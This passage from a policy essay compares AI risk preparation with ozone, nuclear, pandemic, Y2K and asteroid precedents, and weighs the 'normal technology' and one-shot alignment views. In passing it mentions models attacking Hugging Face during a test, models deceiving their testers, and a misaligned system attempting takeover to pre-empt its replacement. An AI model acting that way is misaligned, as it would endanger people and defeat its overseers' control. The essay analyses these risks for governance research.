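| COVID-19, from 2019 | Millions of deaths | Pandemic agreement, 2025, not yet in force |

The amount of harm doesn't explain these results. COVID-19 was by far the deadliest case, yet more than five years later governments had only an unfinished agreement. The ozone hole had killed nobody when it was discovered, but its discovery led to one of the most successful environmental treaties.

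Preparation explains more. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency could bring the Soviet Union and Western countries together because both sides were already members. It had also published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and sending help, the subjects of the two treaties. Countries had signed a general agreement on the ozone layer about two months before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. The chemical company DuPont came to support limits once it had substitutes to sell. It also helped that the source of Chernobyl's fallout was clear, whereas governments still argue about the origin of COVID-19. Six famous events can't prove a rule, but they make it hard to believe that a shock is enough by itself.

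Preparation for AI risks is poor by this standard. There is no international agency with inspectors and no agreed remedy, and governments may not hear about every near miss. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the European duty to report incidents has important limits, and that American state laws may not cover events like the Hugging Face attack. Its other examples of the danger of underreporting are a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers, and a breach of an Australian government health portal that June.

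A near miss can also push policy in the wrong direction. In many European countries, opposition to genetically modified crops rose by at least ten percentage points between 1996 and 1999, after the mad cow scare and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. AI Impacts rates both events as barely relevant to genetically modified crops, yet they contributed to a de facto EU moratorium on the crops. A frightening accident with a chatbot could similarly lead to strict rules for chatbots and none for the models that companies use internally.

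Worse, an alarming event could make governments want the technology more. Joliot-Curie's paper had that effect on physicists' governments, and Trump gave his speech about winning in the same month that Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack dominated discussion of AI. Planetary defense never had this problem because asteroids aren't a technology that governments want.

Near misses can still be useful. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but the American nuclear industry responded by creating its own inspection body, and operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl. AI companies and governments could use small incidents to build similar institutions at home, and diplomats could draft an agreement before the next large one. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments can't wait until someone has developed very powerful AI, because the institutions needed to govern it will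 take years to build.

### Separating the assessors from the sellers

Google builds quantum computers, sells security products, and employs some of the researchers who estimate how soon a quantum computer could break encryption. Each new estimate makes its machines look more important and gives customers a reason to buy protection. Yet this conflict of interest has done little visible harm. Other researchers can check Google's calculations, and NIST, which doesn't sell security products, chooses the replacement ciphers.

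An AI company, by contrast, tests its unreleased models, interprets the results and decides whether to release the models, while outsiders see mostly what it chooses to publish. Its interests are also more complicated than Google's, because a frightening test result can advertise a powerful model but can also delay a product that the company has spent billions to develop. The public therefore can't assume that the company exaggerates the danger or that it plays it down.

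The obvious objection to outside assessors is that they know less about a model than the people who trained it. Experts are also so scarce that a separate agency might hire the second-best ones and get their reports months late. Outside groups can have conflicts of interest too, since many depend on donors who got rich from AI.

The Y2K bank examiners show how to deal with some of these practical problems. They needed the right to come in and inspect the evidence and the power to order more work, but they didn't need to know a bank's software as well as its programmers did. An AI company could likewise keep its testers, as long as an outside team could repeat their tests and someone else made the final decision in the most dangerous cases. Of the six lessons, this one probably applies to AI most directly, because it doesn't depend on a known date or repair and would be useful whether the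 danger turned out to be large or small.

### Research that fits many versions of a threat

Vaccine researchers didn't know which virus would cause the next pandemic, but messenger RNA let them adapt quickly when it arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach to AI through "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and better computer security. In their later essay, they add stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to build a biological weapon whether the customer learned the method from an AI model or a textbook.

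Broad preparation can still miss what is unusual about a threat. In 2020, governments had general plans for respiratory pandemics, but had designed them around influenza. Work that is useful for many purposes also has many possible sponsors, so somebody might do it without help from AI risk researchers. AI Impacts looked for remedies that were useful only against the threat in question, because people are likely to neglect those. General research on making models follow instructions also has a drawback, since it has helped companies sell the models.

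Some measures that seem to offer general protection also carry a specific risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favor releasing powerful models openly so that hospitals and small companies can use them for defense, but they concede that this could make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They therefore leave open release off their list of no-regret measures and advise governments to be cautious about it.

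The COVID-19 vaccines depended on both general research and research on specific viruses, which suggests doing both kinds for AI. Messenger RNA worked for many viruses, but scientists learned how to hold the spike protein in the right shape by studying particular ones. For AI, the general work would include improving containment and security, and the specific work would be studying how and why today's models deceive their testers. Researchers can't know how much of the specific work will still apply to later models, which is a reason to fund several approaches.

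### If AI is an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would question the choice of these four fields. They expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organizations can adapt, and to do harm in many familiar ways. On that view, car safety and computer security are better models than preparation for a single great disaster. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover, because attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would fail as soon as someone found a cheaper way to build it.

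They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm against its developers' wishes, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4. It was always going to either hit the Earth or miss, and the roughly 2 percent chance of impact estimated in early 2025 reflected only what astronomers didn't know yet. They argue that the chance of a nuclear war is different because it depends on events that haven't happened, so further observation won't resolve it.

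The asteroid is an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor's purpose. Astronomers took its 2 percent chance of impact seriously and knew which observations would settle the matter, but nobody knows which observations would do that for misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI risk estimates are not based on past cases or precise models, which is a good reason to distrust anyone's exact percentage, including a very low one.

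Recent events have weakened another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They wrote in 2025 that a dangerously literal-minded system would fail early, because it would have to behave well in unimportant tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. But models attacked Hugging Face even though nobody had trusted them with anything outside a test. Still, the damage was limited, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already been asking for better security elsewhere.

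Their position has also become more conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, include alignment, the attempt to give AI the goals its developers intend, among several defenses but want resilience to become central. *AI is not normal technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't put AI in the same category as earlier technologies. Steam engines and electricity also spread gradually, but they could not design their own successors.

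### If there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), have nearly the opposite objection, because they think the older fields make the problem look too easy. In the book's online supplement, quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they argue that researchers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them. However many tests they run beforehand, the alignment must then hold under conditions that arise only once the AI is that powerful.

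*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* develops the argument with space probes. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapor leaked past a valve during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth could have reproduced those conditions exactly. Engineers designed an earlier probe, Viking 1, to let them correct its software by radio. In 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software for pointing its antenna, so they could never send another. The essay's lesson is that a way to correct mistakes is no help once a mistake has broken it.

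The essay also answers the claim that AI companies will learn from many small failures. Many small chances to learn don't add up to a second chance at the whole problem. For example, France fought many battles in 1940 and could lose some of them, but it couldn't go back and build its border defenses in a different place.

That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that AI is such a case. NASA could at least try again, and in 1996 it launched copies of several of the lost probe's instruments toward Mars. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Open testing and near misses could help most before such a system exists. *A non-review* accepts that a system with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway because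 it expects stronger systems to replace it. A failed attempt would warn people, but they still wouldn't know whether the safeguards that stopped that system would stop one with a 95 percent chance.

None of the four fields offers a good test of this claim, because none has had an unrecoverable failure. The nearest comparison is deflecting a large asteroid, where a failed attempt might also leave no time for another. But planners could send several spacecraft, and an asteroid cannot adapt to their efforts as an AI system might.

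### The warnings that left no field behind

All four fields managed to organize, and each began with a danger that had a sound physical or mathematical basis. Mistaken warnings, and correct ones that people ignored, rarely result in an agency or a budget that can be studied later. In 1925 public health researchers warned that lead in gasoline would slowly poison the public, but the US government let sales continue and didn't fully ban leaded gasoline for road vehicles until 1996.

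In each of the four cases, a government body took charge of the danger about 20 years after a clear warning. The true average delay for serious warnings must be longer, because the comparison could only include dangers that a government eventually took charge of, and some dangers never reach that point. The 20-year figure is therefore less reassuring than it might seem to AI researchers who have been waiting for less time than that.

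Mistaken warnings are just as important, because critics think AI risk may be one. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. In AI Impacts' survey, it scored 5.99 for its resemblance to early work on AI, while Y2K scored 5.76. The survey is too rough for that difference to mean much, but the book's score does show that a forecast can share many features with AI risk and still be wrong.

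A fairer study would choose a year, such as 1970, list the dangers that specialists were warning about, and follow each one to the present. Researchers could then compare the warnings that led to organized work with those that didn't, and see how many of each proved right. AI Impacts did include two mistaken predictions, but it found its cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward for suggestions, so it was unlikely to find forgotten warnings.
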